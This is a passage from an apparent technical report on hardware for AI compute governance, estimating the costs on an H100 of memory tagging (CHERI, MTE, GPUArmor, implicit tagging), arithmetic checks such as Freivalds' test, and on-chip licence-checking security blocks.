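Any governance scheme that relies on software needs to protect that software from everything else on the chip. Suppose a small program adds up the operations in a training run and signs the total. If a bug lets another program overwrite the total or read the signing key, the count can't be trusted, even if the counting circuit works correctly. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board* reports estimates that CHERI would have stopped over two-thirds of past vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products and about three-quarters of those in open-source desktop software.

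CHERI can protect the counting program by giving it the only capabilities for the total and the key. Other programs get a sealed capability, which lets them call the counting program at a fixed starting point but not read its memory. A designer could isolate many such programs from each other, because CHERI sets no hardware limit on the number of compartments. Intel's memory protection keys, which mark pages of memory, allow only 16.

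MTE is less suitable for isolation. It has only 16 tags, and any program that can run the tag-setting instructions can change them. Noh and colleagues used numerical software to test MTE as a way of isolating programs from one another. In the worst cases, programs took 26 to 31% longer on the slower Pixel cores, 265% longer on the fastest Pixel core, and 460% longer on AmpereOne.

A governance circuit might also use tags to record accesses. Noh and colleagues tagged a buffer that held a digital signature, so that each access through an untagged pointer caused a mismatch. Their software logged the mismatch and then let the access continue. For small buffers, creating signatures took 1.7 times as long and checking them took 8 times as long. With page permissions instead of tags, the figures were 2.9 and 22.5 times. The slowdown from tagging would be acceptable for a licence key that programs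 seldom read, but not for model weights.

None of this protects governance software from whoever controls the chip's most privileged software. Every capability is derived from the ones the processor holds at start-up, so the first program to run has access to everything. A regulator would need the chip to accept only approved start-up software and keep its debugging connections locked. Like PHMon, CHERI doesn't track where data goes, so it can't protect a copy of the weights that an approved program puts in another program's memory.

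### An estimate for the H100

The estimates below assume one check per clock tick for each of 32 threads in every core, which requires 4,608 checking circuits on the full die. An MTE comparison takes about 60 transistors, while a CHERI check might take 10,000 because it needs two 64-bit comparisons and must unpack the bounds. The tag cache covers twice as much data as the L2 cache, the same ratio as in Joannou and colleagues' four-core system.

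| | MTE, 4 bits per 16 bytes | CHERI, 1 bit per 16 bytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tags in on-chip memory | 210 million transistors | 50 million |
| Tag cache | 190 million transistors | 50 million |
| Checking circuits | under 1 million transistors | 50 million |
| Transistor overhead | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Extra HBM | 2.5 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Extra memory traffic in long reads | 3.1% | at most 0.8% |
| Delay at g = 1.4, from memory traffic | 1.1 months | at most 0.3 months |

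The delays apply to programs limited by memory speed. They don't include the slowdowns measured on Arm's processors, which depend on how those cores order their writes and how often programs allocate memory. A GPU's many threads could hide some of these slowdowns.

CHERI's wider pointers could be a larger problem than its tags. If each of a core's 2,048 threads kept one pointer in its registers, the extra 64 bits per pointer would fill 16 KB, or 6% of the core's register file.

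## Checking memory accesses on a GPU

Researchers at Nvidia and Cambridge have designed memory checks for GPUs. In simulation or on an FPGA, the checks make programs take 0 to 8% longer on average. Arm's tag checks made programs take 56% longer on the fastest Pixel core, but a phone processor handles memory very differently from a GPU.

### How a GPU reads memory

A GPU core runs its threads in groups of 32, which Nvidia calls warps. The threads in a warp carry out the same instruction at the same time, usually on neighbouring data. If the threads read 32 consecutive 4-byte numbers from an array, the core merges the reads into a single 128-byte transaction. A checking circuit can then look up the array's limits once instead of 32 times. If the threads read scattered addresses, the core can't merge the reads, and the circuit may need many more lookups.

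A GPU can also hide slow lookups by working on other warps in the meantime.

*GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 GPU programs that chip designers use as test cases, from molecular simulation to 5G decoding. Only about 6% of the instructions accessed main memory, and another 6% accessed the shared memory inside each core. The programs also tended to request memory in large blocks. Three had more than 1,000 blocks allocated at once, but none accessed more than seven at the same moment. A core therefore needs to keep the address limits of only a few blocks nearby.

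### GPUArmor: one table entry for each block

GPUArmor, designed by Nvidia researchers, keeps one table entry for each block of memory that a program requests, however large the block is. The entry holds the block's starting address, its size and a random tag. Arm's memory tagging stores a copy of a block's 4-bit tag for every 16 bytes of the block, so a 32 KB block needs 1 KB of tags. GPUArmor needs 32 bytes for the same block, 16 for the entry and 16 to link it into a search tree.

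The program's pointer carries the same tag in its unused upper bits. Systems with the longest addresses have 7 such bits, and older ones have 16.

Suppose a program requests 400 bytes for an array of 100 numbers. The allocator returns address 5,120 with tag 37. Thread 120 then tries to read element 120, which would be at address 5,600. GPUArmor handles this in two steps:

- An instruction that the compiler has added takes the original pointer, 5,120, and finds the entry for its block.
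- A second added instruction, just before the read, subtracts the block's start from the address. The result, 480, is more than the block's size of 400, so the GPU raises an error.

The first step has to use the original pointer because address 5,600 may lie inside another block. A search for 5,600 would then find that block's entry, and the read would be within its limits, leaving the tag as the only protection. The compiler found the start of the block for 55.5% of the checks. For another 36%, it found a different address inside the block, which is usually good enough. The remaining 8.5% relied on the tag alone, and a 7-bit tag catches 99.2% of errors.

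When the program frees the block, the software changes the tag in the entry to a reserved value, so old pointers no longer match it. Like Arm's tags, GPUArmor can't detect an overflow from one field to another inside the same block.

The added hardware sits between the circuit that merges memory accesses and the L1 cache. It consists of a unit that searches the tree, a buffer for recently used entries in each core, and the comparison logic. The buffer matters most when the table is slow to search:

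| How GPUArmor organises the entries | Extra run time without a buffer | With an 8-entry buffer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A list, searched from the start | 152% | 15% |
| A search tree | 16% | 8% |
| An ideal table that needs no search | 7% | 7% |

These are averages over the 28 programs. With the tree and the buffer, the worst program took 45% longer. Most of the slowdown occurred because the added instructions interfered with the compiler's usual optimisations. When Ibn Ziad and colleagues removed this effect, the average slowdown fell from 8% to 2.3% and the worst from 45% to 9%.

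In a program written to defeat the buffer, the 32 threads of each warp read from 32 different blocks. The program took 65% longer with 8 buffer entries and 39% longer with 32.

The other overheads are small. The table took 0.0005% of the memory the programs used. A 16-entry buffer needs 384 bytes per core, and Ibn Ziad and colleagues estimate its area at 0.2% of a typical L1 cache. Each lookup uses about 5% as much energy as a cache access.

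A second version of GPUArmor works with existing programs without the compiler. The hardware looks up an entry on every access and relies more heavily on the tag. Programs took 2.2% longer on average and 18% longer at worst. The main test set contains no AI models, but a second set of mostly older programs includes a recommendation model and matrix multiplication. Programs in that second set took 6% longer on average.

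For AI governance, a table entry could also hold a label such as "protected weights", though GPUArmor has no such field. A model with 1,000 separate blocks of weights would need 32 KB of entries, whether the weights took up one gigabyte or fifty.

### Two earlier designs: cuCatch and GPUShield

GPUArmor developed from cuCatch, the same researchers' debugging tool, which makes similar checks entirely in software. On the 28 programs, cuCatch added 36% to the average run time, and the program it slowed most took 2.2 times as long. It also stores 4 bytes for every 32 bytes of data, so it uses 12.5% more memory, which would be 10 GB on the H100.

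GPUShield, from 2022, uses the upper bits of a pointer as an entry number in a table of bounds. This makes each lookup very fast, and the reported average slowdown is only 0.8%. But with 7 spare bits, the table can cover only 128 blocks of memory. GPUShield also can't update the table once the GPU program starts, so it can't protect memory that the program requests while running.

Anyone who can alter a pointer can easily evade GPUShield. Naylor, Joannou and colleagues (2026), in *CHERI-SIMT*, point out that nothing stops a program from changing the entry number. To save time, GPUShield also marks some pointers as safe to use without a check, and a forged pointer with this mark could reach any address.

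*Let-Me-In* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2025) removes the limit on the number of blocks by aligning them to powers of two, so that the pointer itself can hold the bounds. However, the padding uses extra memory.

### Hiding tags in error-correction bits

The H100 already reads check bits along with its data so that it can correct flipped bits. *Implicit Memory Tagging* (Sullivan, Ibn Ziad and colleagues, 2023) showed that a GPU can use the same check bits to verify a tag without storing the tag anywhere. The method therefore needs no extra memory or memory traffic.

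HBM3, the type of memory in the 700-watt H100, provides 16 check bits for every 32 bytes of data. When the circuit recalculates the check bits, they can differ from the stored ones in 65,535 patterns. Identifying a single flipped bit uses 272 of these patterns, one for each of the 256 data bits and 16 check bits. Sullivan and colleagues use 32,767 of the others to indicate a wrong tag, which allows a 15-bit tag.

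A smaller code shows how this works. Take 4 data bits and 4 check bits, where each data bit affects a different set of three check bits. Add a 2-bit tag. If its first bit is 1, the circuit flips the first two check bits, and if its second bit is 1, it flips the last two. Suppose a program writes the data 1000 with tag 10:

| Step | Check bits |
| --- | --- |
| Calculated from the data alone | 1110 |
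| Stored in memory, after tag 10 flips the first two | 0010 |
| Recalculated when a pointer with tag 10 reads the data | 0010 |
| Recalculated when a pointer with tag 01 reads the data | 1101 |

When the pointer has the correct tag, the check bits match the stored ones. With the wrong tag, all four differ, so the circuit reports an error that it can't correct. The circuit can still correct a single flipped bit, because that always causes one or three differences, while a wrong tag always causes two or four.

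Two flipped bits also cause an even number of differences, so the circuit can mistake damaged data for a wrong tag. The GPU must therefore stop the program whenever the tags seem not to match. Noh and colleagues used Arm's tags to record a forbidden access and let the program continue, but a governance circuit couldn't do that with this method. Software also can't safely read a tag back from memory, so the GPU's driver has to keep its own list if it needs to know each block's tag.

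The method is weaker when a wrong tag and a random data error occur together. The circuit misses 0.4% of such cases with 16 check bits and 26% with 10. The two errors rarely coincide by accident, but an attacker might flip bits deliberately by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory, a technique called Rowhammer. Sullivan and colleagues leave such attacks to other defences.

Each tag also covers 32 bytes instead of Arm's 16, so small blocks need padding. The padding increased memory use by only 0.21% on average in programs that use more than 1 MB.

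Sullivan and colleagues synthesised the circuits for a 16-nanometre process. Supporting the tag added 156 gates (about 10%) to each circuit that calculates check bits and 385 gates (about 8%) to each circuit that verifies them. It added no delay. The gate counts exclude the wiring needed to carry the tag to the L2 cache along with each address.

They also simulated ordinary stored tags on an Nvidia GPU, using 193 programs. With one byte of tag for every 32 bytes, which takes as much space as Arm's tags, AI programs took 1.8% longer on average and 14% longer at worst. Scientific programs took 3.7% longer on average and 32% longer at worst. The programs that slowed most read small, scattered pieces of data while the memory was already busy.

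### Saving check bits in ordinary memory

MUSE, a design from Columbia University, makes room for tags by using fewer check bits. It is based on residue codes, which engineers developed in the 1960s and 70s to check arithmetic (Manzhosov, Hastings and colleagues, *Revisiting Residue Codes for Modern Memories*, 2022).

A residue code multiplies each number by a fixed multiplier before storing it. If the multiplier is 19, the memory stores the number 5 as 95. When the processor reads the number back, it divides by 19. A remainder of 0 means it has found no error. Suppose the bit worth 8 flips from 1 to 0, so 95 becomes 87. Dividing 87 by 19 leaves a remainder of 11. For a stored number this short, only that flip gives a remainder of 11, so the circuit adds the 8 back.

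Servers often need to survive the failure of an entire memory chip, which damages several bits at once. MUSE spreads the bits across the chips in a chosen order so that each possible failure leaves a different remainder. It uses about 30% fewer check bits than the usual code, saving at least four bits, enough for one of Arm's tags. A division circuit built for a single fixed multiplier takes about three clock cycles, while a general one can take 70.

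Manzhosov and colleagues report that storing tags in the saved bits reduced memory bandwidth use by 12% and memory power by up to 3%. Unlike implicit tagging, MUSE stores the actual tag, so software can read it back. Sullivan and colleagues object that the saved bits could have detected more errors instead. They estimate that giving up one check bit roughly doubles the risk of missing a severe error.

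### CHERI in a GPU core

CHERI's wide pointers looked like a serious problem for GPUs, because a core with 2,048 threads has a very large register file. Naylor and colleagues at Cambridge added CHERI to SIMTight, an open-source GPU core with 32-bit registers. A CHERI pointer on this core has 65 bits, with 32 for the address and 33 for the bounds, permissions and hidden validity bit. Widening every register to hold a pointer would make the register file 103% larger.

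The 32 threads in a warp usually read different elements of the same array, so their pointers have different addresses but the same bounds and permissions. Naylor and colleagues therefore put addresses and bounds in separate register files. When a warp writes pointers to a register, the hardware compares the 32 sets of bounds and stores them once if they match. Otherwise, it stores all 32 in a larger memory that ordinary data also uses. A 32-bit mask marks any threads whose register holds a plain number, so those threads don't force the hardware to store all 32 sets of bounds separately.

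This reduced the overhead from 103% to 14%. Only one of 14 test programs needed to store the bounds separately, and it did so because the compiler had merged pointers to two different arrays. No program kept pointers in more than half of its registers. If the compiler guaranteed this limit, the overhead would fall to 7%, according to Naylor and colleagues. The 14% is relative to a register file that SIMTight had already compressed to 45% of its full size, and would be about 6% relative to an uncompressed one.

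The remaining overhead is mostly logic. CHERI initially increased the core's logic on the FPGA by 32%. Naylor and colleagues then moved rarely used operations, such as setting a pointer's bounds, into one unit that all 32 arithmetic lanes share. This reduced the increase to 18%, slightly more than another 32-bit multiplier in each lane would add. The bounds check itself takes less than a twentieth of the logic of such a multiplier.

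Programs took 1.6% longer on average, and the clock speed didn't change. But when Naylor and colleagues rewrote the test programs in Rust, a language that checks array bounds in software, those checks alone added 34% to the run time.

SIMTight has a single core and no data caches, so these results don't cover the network and caches that many cores would share. It also has no matrix units.

A separate checker between an accelerator and main memory would avoid changing the accelerator. Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025) built such a checker using CHERI and measured an average slowdown of 1.4%. Cheng (2026) points out in *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization* that the hardware that usually controls an accelerator's access to memory can only protect whole pages. For a GPU, however, Naylor and colleagues say that a separate checker would have trouble working out which permission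 applies to which access. It also couldn't protect the shared memory inside the cores.

### How strong the evidence is

| Design | Evidence for run time | Evidence for hardware overhead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUArmor | Simulation of Nvidia's GA100, the generation before the H100 | Estimate from a model of memories |
| Implicit memory tagging | Inferred, because the method adds no traffic or delay | Synthesis of the check-bit circuits |
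| CHERI in SIMTight | Programs run on an FPGA | Synthesis for the same FPGA |

None of these results comes from a manufactured GPU with the checks built in. GPUArmor's simulation used recordings of programs running on a real GPU, so the mix of instructions is realistic. But simulations of memory tagging can be badly wrong, as Arm's early estimates were.

Probably no GPU on sale in late 2026 has checks like these. When Ibn Ziad and colleagues compared existing protections for GPUs in January 2026, they listed only research designs and software tools. Current GPUs keep the memory of different programs apart, but they don't separate the blocks of memory within one program. Server CPUs are further ahead. Kaushik and colleagues describe tag checks in a processor that Ampere launched in 2024.

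### If the owner of the chip is the attacker

Both Nvidia designs protect a flawed program from someone who can only send it malicious input. The owner of an AI chip can do much more, because the owner chooses which programs run on it.

In GPUArmor's main version, the checks are instructions in the program, so an owner could compile the program without them. The version without compiler support checks accesses in hardware, but it skips any pointer whose tag is 0 so that older code still works. An owner could therefore avoid the checks by writing a program that clears the tag. A governance version would have to check every access and let only locked firmware change the table.

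Implicit memory tagging has no such exception, but an owner could guess the tag. There are about 33,000 usable tags, and a wrong guess stops the program. If the owner restarted the program every second and the tag changed each time, guessing correctly would take about nine hours on average. CHERI's pointers don't have this weakness, because a program can't forge them.

### An estimate for the H100

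For GPUArmor, the estimate assumes a 16-entry buffer and 32 bounds checks per core, which take roughly 250,000 transistors. For implicit tagging, it assumes each core handles four 32-byte pieces of data per clock cycle, and doubles the circuits to cover the L2 cache. For CHERI, it adds logic 1.25 times the size of a 32-bit multiplier to each of the 128 ordinary arithmetic lanes in each core. The upper figure doubles that logic because the H100 uses 64-bit addresses.

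| | GPUArmor | Implicit memory tagging | CHERI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added transistors | 36 million | 4 million | 1.0 to 1.8 billion |
| Transistor overhead | 0.05% | 0.005% | 1.3 to 2.2% |
| Extra HBM | 0.4 MB | None | 0.6 GB |
| Extra run time | 2.3 to 8% | None | 1.6% |
| Delay at g = 1.4, from run time | 0.8 to 2.7 months | None | 0.6 months |

CHERI's overhead in SIMTight is higher than the 0.2% estimated from CPU designs because it includes the logic for creating and changing pointers, which each lane needs. The 0.2% estimate counted only the circuits that check accesses.

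Arm-style tags stored in main memory seem to cause a slightly shorter delay than estimated earlier. The 1.8% overhead that Sullivan and colleagues found for AI programs corresponds to a delay of 0.6 months, while the earlier estimate, based on memory traffic alone, was 1.1 months.

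## Checking the arithmetic itself

Tags can stop a program from reading protected weights, but they can't show whether the chip multiplied those weights correctly. The hardware has to repeat at least part of the calculation to detect a wrong result, so the overhead depends on how much it repeats.

### Two cores in lockstep

The most direct method, called lockstep, runs the same program on two identical cores and compares their outputs. Arm offers it in the Cortex-R5, a processor for cars, medical devices and industrial equipment. If the outputs don't match, the hardware signals an error and the rest of the system handles it. In chips from Texas Instruments (2022) that contain pairs of these cores, each pair can either do separate work or run in lockstep, where the second core's logic only checks the first.

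Lockstep roughly doubles the area and power of a core, although comparing the two cores' outputs takes little hardware. Two Cortex-A76AE cores in lockstep do the work of one, according to EEJournal. Lockstep also misses design errors, because identical cores produce the same wrong result.

### DIVA: a simple core that checks a complicated one

Much of a fast processor core predicts branches and reorders instructions. This makes programs faster but doesn't change the correct answer, so a checker can leave that hardware out. Austin's *DIVA* (1999) proposed a small checker at the end of the pipeline, where results become permanent.

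For each instruction, the main core sends the checker the inputs it used and the result it got. The checker repeats the operation and compares the results. At the same time, it rereads the inputs from the registers and memory to confirm that the core used the right values. If anything differs, the checker substitutes the correct value, empties the pipeline and restarts the core. A timer detects when the core has stopped completely.

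The checker can be simple because it never has to wait for an earlier result. Suppose a program computes b = a + 1 and then c = 2b. The main core must compute b before it can start on c. The checker receives values for both, so it can check the two instructions at the same time.

Austin simulated nine programs, which ran 3% slower on average with the checker and 14% slower at worst. Most of the slowdown came from competition for the data cache. Adding a cache port for the checker reduced the average slowdown to 0.1%, and adding register ports as well reduced it to 0.03%. Austin did not build the checker or measure its area. A checker of this kind would add about 6% to the area of the Alpha 21264, a large processor of the same period.

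A GPU core would benefit less from this approach because it has less prediction and reordering hardware to leave out and far more arithmetic to repeat.

### Argus: checking without repeating

*Argus* (Meixner, Bauer and Sorin, 2007) describes a checker for simple cores, where a DIVA checker would be almost as large as the core. Argus checks separately whether the program follows a valid path, whether each instruction gets the right inputs, and whether the arithmetic is correct. To check the path and the inputs, the hardware computes short signatures as the program runs and compares them with signatures the compiler put in the program.

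Argus checks arithmetic with residue codes, the method behind Columbia's MUSE design. For example, in 17 × 23 = 391, dividing 17 and 23 by 7 leaves remainders of 3 and 2. Their product is 6, which matches the remainder when 391 is divided by 7. If the bit worth 8 flips in the result, 391 becomes 399, which leaves a remainder of 0, so the checker detects the error. The checker needs only a tiny multiplier, since it multiplies just the remainders. It catches any single flipped bit but misses errors that are multiples of 7.

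The Argus prototype slowed programs by less than 4% on average and added less than 17% to the chip's area. In *Experiences in Developing and Evaluating a Low-Cost Soft-Error-Tolerant Multicore Processor*, Ingalls, Jacobvitz and colleagues combined Argus with cache checks and error recovery. Their three-core processor used 16% more area and 18% more power, and programs took 20% longer to run. They injected 8.6 million errors, most of which had no effect. Of those that the hardware detected or that changed the output, 5.3% corrupted the output undetected.

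These cores had no floating-point units, so the results don't show how much overhead Argus would add to AI arithmetic. *Argus-G* (Nathan and Sorin, 2015) adapts Argus to GPU cores but describes the overheads only as relatively low. Another GPU design, *REFU Redundant Execution with Idle Functional Units Fault Tolerant GPGPU architecture*, repeats instructions on arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. It slowed programs by 2% on average and raised peak power by 10%. A chip that keeps its matrix units busy would have few idle ones available to repeat instructions.

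### Why operators want to check AI chips

Companies that run large numbers of processors already have a reason to check arithmetic. A defective chip can return a wrong number without signalling an error, a failure engineers call silent data corruption. Khosla (2026) recounts in *Calibrating the Checksum* that Google traced such errors to manufacturing defects in processor cores, and that both Google and Meta found more of them than software engineers expect. ECC protects stored data but not the arithmetic circuits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the gates of a data-centre GPU for three million simulator-hours, and it also attributes silent errors to faults in unprotected logic.

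Training a large model increases the risk because thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s. Google's Gemini team estimated that silent errors could affect its training every one to two weeks, according to *TrainSDC* (2026). Some of these errors fade as training continues. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) that others could cause sudden jumps in the model's error or permanently change its parameters. They tested a method that repeats the latest training step when it detects a suspicious update, and it worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

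### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Most AI arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and checking a large product takes much less work than computing it. Huang and Abraham published the standard method in 1984. It adds up rows or columns and tests whether the totals agree.

Take a small product C = AB:

| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
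| C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these two totals gives 1·11 + 2·15 = 41 and 3·11 + 4·15 = 93. The rows of C also add up to 41 and 93, so the check passes.

Now suppose a fault changes the 50 to 58. The bottom row of C then adds up to 101 instead of 93, and the right-hand column adds up to 80 instead of 72. The two wrong sums locate the error in the bottom right corner, and subtracting the difference of 8 corrects it.

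Plain totals are good at catching accidental errors, but someone who chooses the errors can evade them. For example, adding 8 to one number and subtracting 8 from another in the same row leaves the row's total unchanged, and a cheat could make the column totals match too.

### Freivalds' test

Freivalds' test replaces the plain totals with random ones. The checker picks a vector r of n random numbers and compares A(Br) with Cr. For n-by-n matrices, it computes three matrix-vector products: Br, then A times the result, and Cr. Each takes n² multiplications, while the full product takes n³ by the ordinary method. The overhead is therefore

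3n² / n³ = 3/n

| Size of the product | Multiplications to compute it | Multiplications to check it | Overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 by 4,096 | 68.7 billion | 50.3 million | 0.07% |
| 16 by 16 | 4,096 | 768 | 19% |

Checking a large finished product adds almost no arithmetic, but a matrix unit works on tiles of about 16 by 16, and checking each tile product separately adds about 19%. A designer can reduce this to about 12.5% by computing Cr only once for each output tile, after the matrix unit has added all the tile products into it.

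In exact arithmetic, if the checker chooses each entry of r from m possible values, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1/m. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C contains a nonzero number d, and the test misses the error only if that row multiplied by r gives 0. When the other entries of r are fixed, at most one value of the entry that multiplies d can make the total 0. *Maverick* (2026) gives the same bound for arithmetic in a finite field, a number system without rounding.

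Freivalds' original test used vectors of only 0s and 1s, according to *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017), so a wrong product could pass half the time. Repeating the test 20 times with new vectors reduces that probability to about one in a million. The 20 repeats add only 1.5% to the work of the 4,096-by-4,096 product, but for a 16-by-16 tile they take nearly four times as much work as the multiplication.

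The test saves nothing if one of the matrices is a single vector, because computing Br then takes as much work as computing the product. A language model that answers one user at a time does many multiplications of this kind. *Slalom* (2018) avoids the problem for finished models. Their weights don't change, so the checker can multiply them by r in advance and reuse the result. It has to keep r secret, because anyone who knew r could choose errors that cancel out in the test.

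### How rounding hides errors

Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so A(Br) and Cr usually differ slightly even when the chip works correctly. The checker has to allow some difference, so it can miss small errors.

The classical allowance is K·u, where K is the number of products summed for each entry and u is the rounding error of one operation. The formula holds only if K·u is at most 0.01. According to Khosla, when K is 4,096, K·u is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but about 32 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training.

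Khosla measured the normal differences instead, using 20,000 bfloat16 products on an Nvidia T4 GPU. He set the allowance so that a healthy chip should raise one false alarm per million products. The check caught 304 of 400 single-bit flips (76%) in the exponent, which sets a number's scale. This fell short of the 90% target he had set in advance. It caught none of the 600 samples with flips in the least significant bits. Khosla changed the bits after the products had been computed, so these rates don't show how many real hardware faults the check would catch.

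Evidence from defective machines is worse. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examined machines that a cloud company had taken out of service because of silent errors. Khosla reports that checksums in 32-bit arithmetic missed the errors on 14 of 15 machines, apparently because the errors were small enough to be mistaken for rounding errors. Small errors can still matter. On the worst machine, they amounted to 5.1% of the size of a training update, according to *Kernel Contracts* (2026).

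It helps to check the result before the chip rounds it. Matrix units add 16-bit products in 32-bit registers, then usually round the total back to 16 bits. In *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) check the 32-bit totals. Moving these larger numbers to memory adds about 11% to the multiplication time on an H100 when K is 4,096, and 58% when K is 768. A circuit inside the core could read the totals without moving them.

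Rounding also makes it harder to compare results between chips, because they may add the same numbers in different orders. *TAO* (2025) therefore accepts any result within a measured tolerance for each type of operation. If two parties disagree about a model's output, the protocol narrows the dispute to one operation and checks only that.

### Measured overheads on an H100

Software can run these checks on existing GPUs, but they take much longer than the number of multiplications suggests. *Kernel Contracts* timed Freivalds' test on an H100 with 32-bit numbers and ten random vectors:

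| Size of the product | Overhead from counting multiplications | Measured extra time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 2.9% | 185% |
| 4,096 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 16,384 | 0.2% | 1.06% |
| 32,768 | 0.1% | 0.48% |

The check does little arithmetic on each number it reads, so memory speed limits it. Running the ten vectors together helps because the GPU can reuse the data. Running them one at a time took 55% extra time at size 4,096, instead of about 8%.

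The overhead is higher for 16-bit arithmetic, because the matrix units finish the product sooner while the check still has to read the data. Napolean and colleagues timed their check on one layer of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. The check took longer than the multiplication itself, at 0.62 to 0.69 milliseconds compared with about 0.47. Their method is related to Freivalds' test but can also locate errors. In new tests with faults injected during the multiplication, it found and repaired 158 of 160.

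Building the checksum into the multiplication software avoids reading the data again. Napolean and colleagues report that FT-GEMM, an earlier method of this kind for 32-bit numbers, added 8.89% overhead on average. But chipmakers' own multiplication libraries are usually closed, so outsiders can't modify them.

An inspector looking for deliberate cheating could check a random sample instead. If 1% of a million products were false, checking 1,000 of them would almost certainly expose at least one, as long as the owner couldn't predict which products would be checked. Sampling works less well for hardware faults, because a single rare error can do damage and the sample would probably miss it.

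### What a correct product can't show

Freivalds' test checks that C is the product of A and B, but not whether the owner had permission to multiply them. A correct product passes even if the weights were stolen or the matrices came from a training run that the owner declared as something else. An owner could also submit only the permitted products. Verifying a declared workload therefore takes further evidence about what ran on the chip.

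The test can show whether the chip used particular weights if the checker knows them in advance. Suppose a rule requires an approved model to score every output for harm. The checker could store the product of each of that model's weight matrices and a secret vector r. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it would store 4,096 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A result from different weights would then almost certainly fail, unless the difference was small enough to pass for rounding error. The checker would also have to verify the steps between the matrix multiplications and confirm that the model had received the right output to score.

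### An estimate for the H100

The estimates below use the earlier transistor budget for the H100. The tile check adds 19% to the 16-bit arithmetic in the matrix units. The last row assumes a circuit beside the memory controllers that applies Freivalds' test to matrices as they move to and from HBM. At 3 terabytes a second, the circuit must process 1.5 trillion 16-bit numbers each second. Each number needs one multiplication and one addition, so the test takes about 830 multiply-add circuits.

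| Check | Added transistors | Transistor overhead | Delay at g = 1.4, from transistors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole chip in lockstep | 80 billion | 100% | 25 months |
| All 16-bit matrix and 32-bit arithmetic done twice | 7 to 12 billion | 9 to 16% | 3 to 5 months |
| Freivalds' test on every tile | 1.1 to 2.1 billion | 1.4 to 2.6% | 0.5 to 0.9 months |
| Freivalds' test beside the memory | about 30 million, plus buffers and control | 0.04% | under 0.1 months |

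Power use could worsen the figures in the middle two rows. By Dally's figures, doing the arithmetic twice would add nearly 80% to the energy of a 16-bit matrix instruction, and the tile check would add about 15%. On a chip already at its power limit, the extra energy could mean a delay of up to five months.

The circuit beside the memory would miss any product that never leaves the chip. Modern software often computes attention, a central step in language models, without storing the intermediate product. The circuit would also need to receive B before A, or store enough data to reorder them, and the estimate doesn't include that storage.

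## Thousands of licence-checking blocks on one chip

Checksums don't show whether a chip's owner has permission to use it, which is the only thing a licence covers. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into an accelerator. Each block stops part of the chip unless the block has recently received a valid licence. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

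### How a block gains and spends its allowance

Suppose a block controls a switch in the chip's internal network, which sends data left if the first bit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. The block keeps a number called the usage allowance and goes through this cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is 0 and the switch passes no data.
2. The block generates a 128-bit random number. The chip's owner sends it to whoever issues licences, such as a regulator.
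3. The issuer signs the number with a private key and returns the signature as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that is wired into its circuits. If the signature is valid for the current random number, the block raises the allowance by a specified amount.
5. Each piece of data that passes through the switch lowers the allowance by one. At 0, the switch stops until another licence arrives.

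An owner can't reuse a licence, because the block generates a new random number each time. The public key can check signatures but can't create them, so the block holds no secret. Petrie uses thousands of blocks because someone tampering with the chip would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them.

If the issuer stops signing, the chip runs until its allowances are used up. The design doesn't rely on an "off" signal, because nobody can reliably send one to a smuggled chip with no internet connection. A block uses its allowance only when data passes through it, so an idle chip can keep its allowance for as long as it has power.

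The licence permits any calculation. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular model weights or approved workloads, but doesn't design them. The random number doesn't identify the chip, so an owner could leave approved chips idle and use their licences on smuggled ones, unless the issuer has another way to tell which chip sent the request.

### Redoing the transistor count

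Checking the signature takes nearly all of a block's transistors. Petrie bases its size on Wenger and Hutter's *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*. Their processor has an area of 8,958 gate equivalents, each the area of one four-transistor NAND gate. Petrie's count is:

- 9,000 gates × 4 = 36,000 transistors, rounded up to 40,000 per block
- 40,000 × 10,000 blocks = 400 million transistors
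- 400 million / 80 billion = 0.5%

The rounding leaves roughly enough transistors for the rest of the block. Storing the random number takes 128 flip-flops. If a licence lasts half a day and the switch handles one piece of data per clock tick at 1.8 GHz, the allowance can reach 78 trillion pieces, and storing that number takes another 47 flip-flops. At twenty to thirty transistors each, the 175 flip-flops need 3,500 to 5,300 transistors. The circuit that produces the randomness can use as few as 70 transistors.

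However, Wenger and Hutter's processor uses cryptography that is too weak for this purpose. Breaking one of its 163-bit signatures takes about 2⁸¹ steps, while current US standards require at least 2¹¹². The 192-bit design in *Low-Resource Hardware Design* (Wenger, Feldhofer and Felber, 2011) needed about 12,000 gate equivalents. A 256-bit version, which would be about as hard to break as the 128-bit random number is to guess, might need 20,000. Each block would then have about 85,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would add 1.1% to the H100's transistor count.

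The signature checks would use very little energy. The slow step in a check takes Wenger and Hutter's processor 285,000 clock ticks. Each check needs two of these steps, which take about 6 milliseconds at 100 MHz. Even on their old 130-nanometre process, checking one licence in each of 10,000 blocks would use about 0.18 joules, as much as the H100 uses in about a quarter of a millisecond at full power. The allowance counters need more energy because they run all the time. By Dally's figures, 10,000 of them would draw about 3 watts if they all counted on every tick.

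### Blocks that use other kinds of secret

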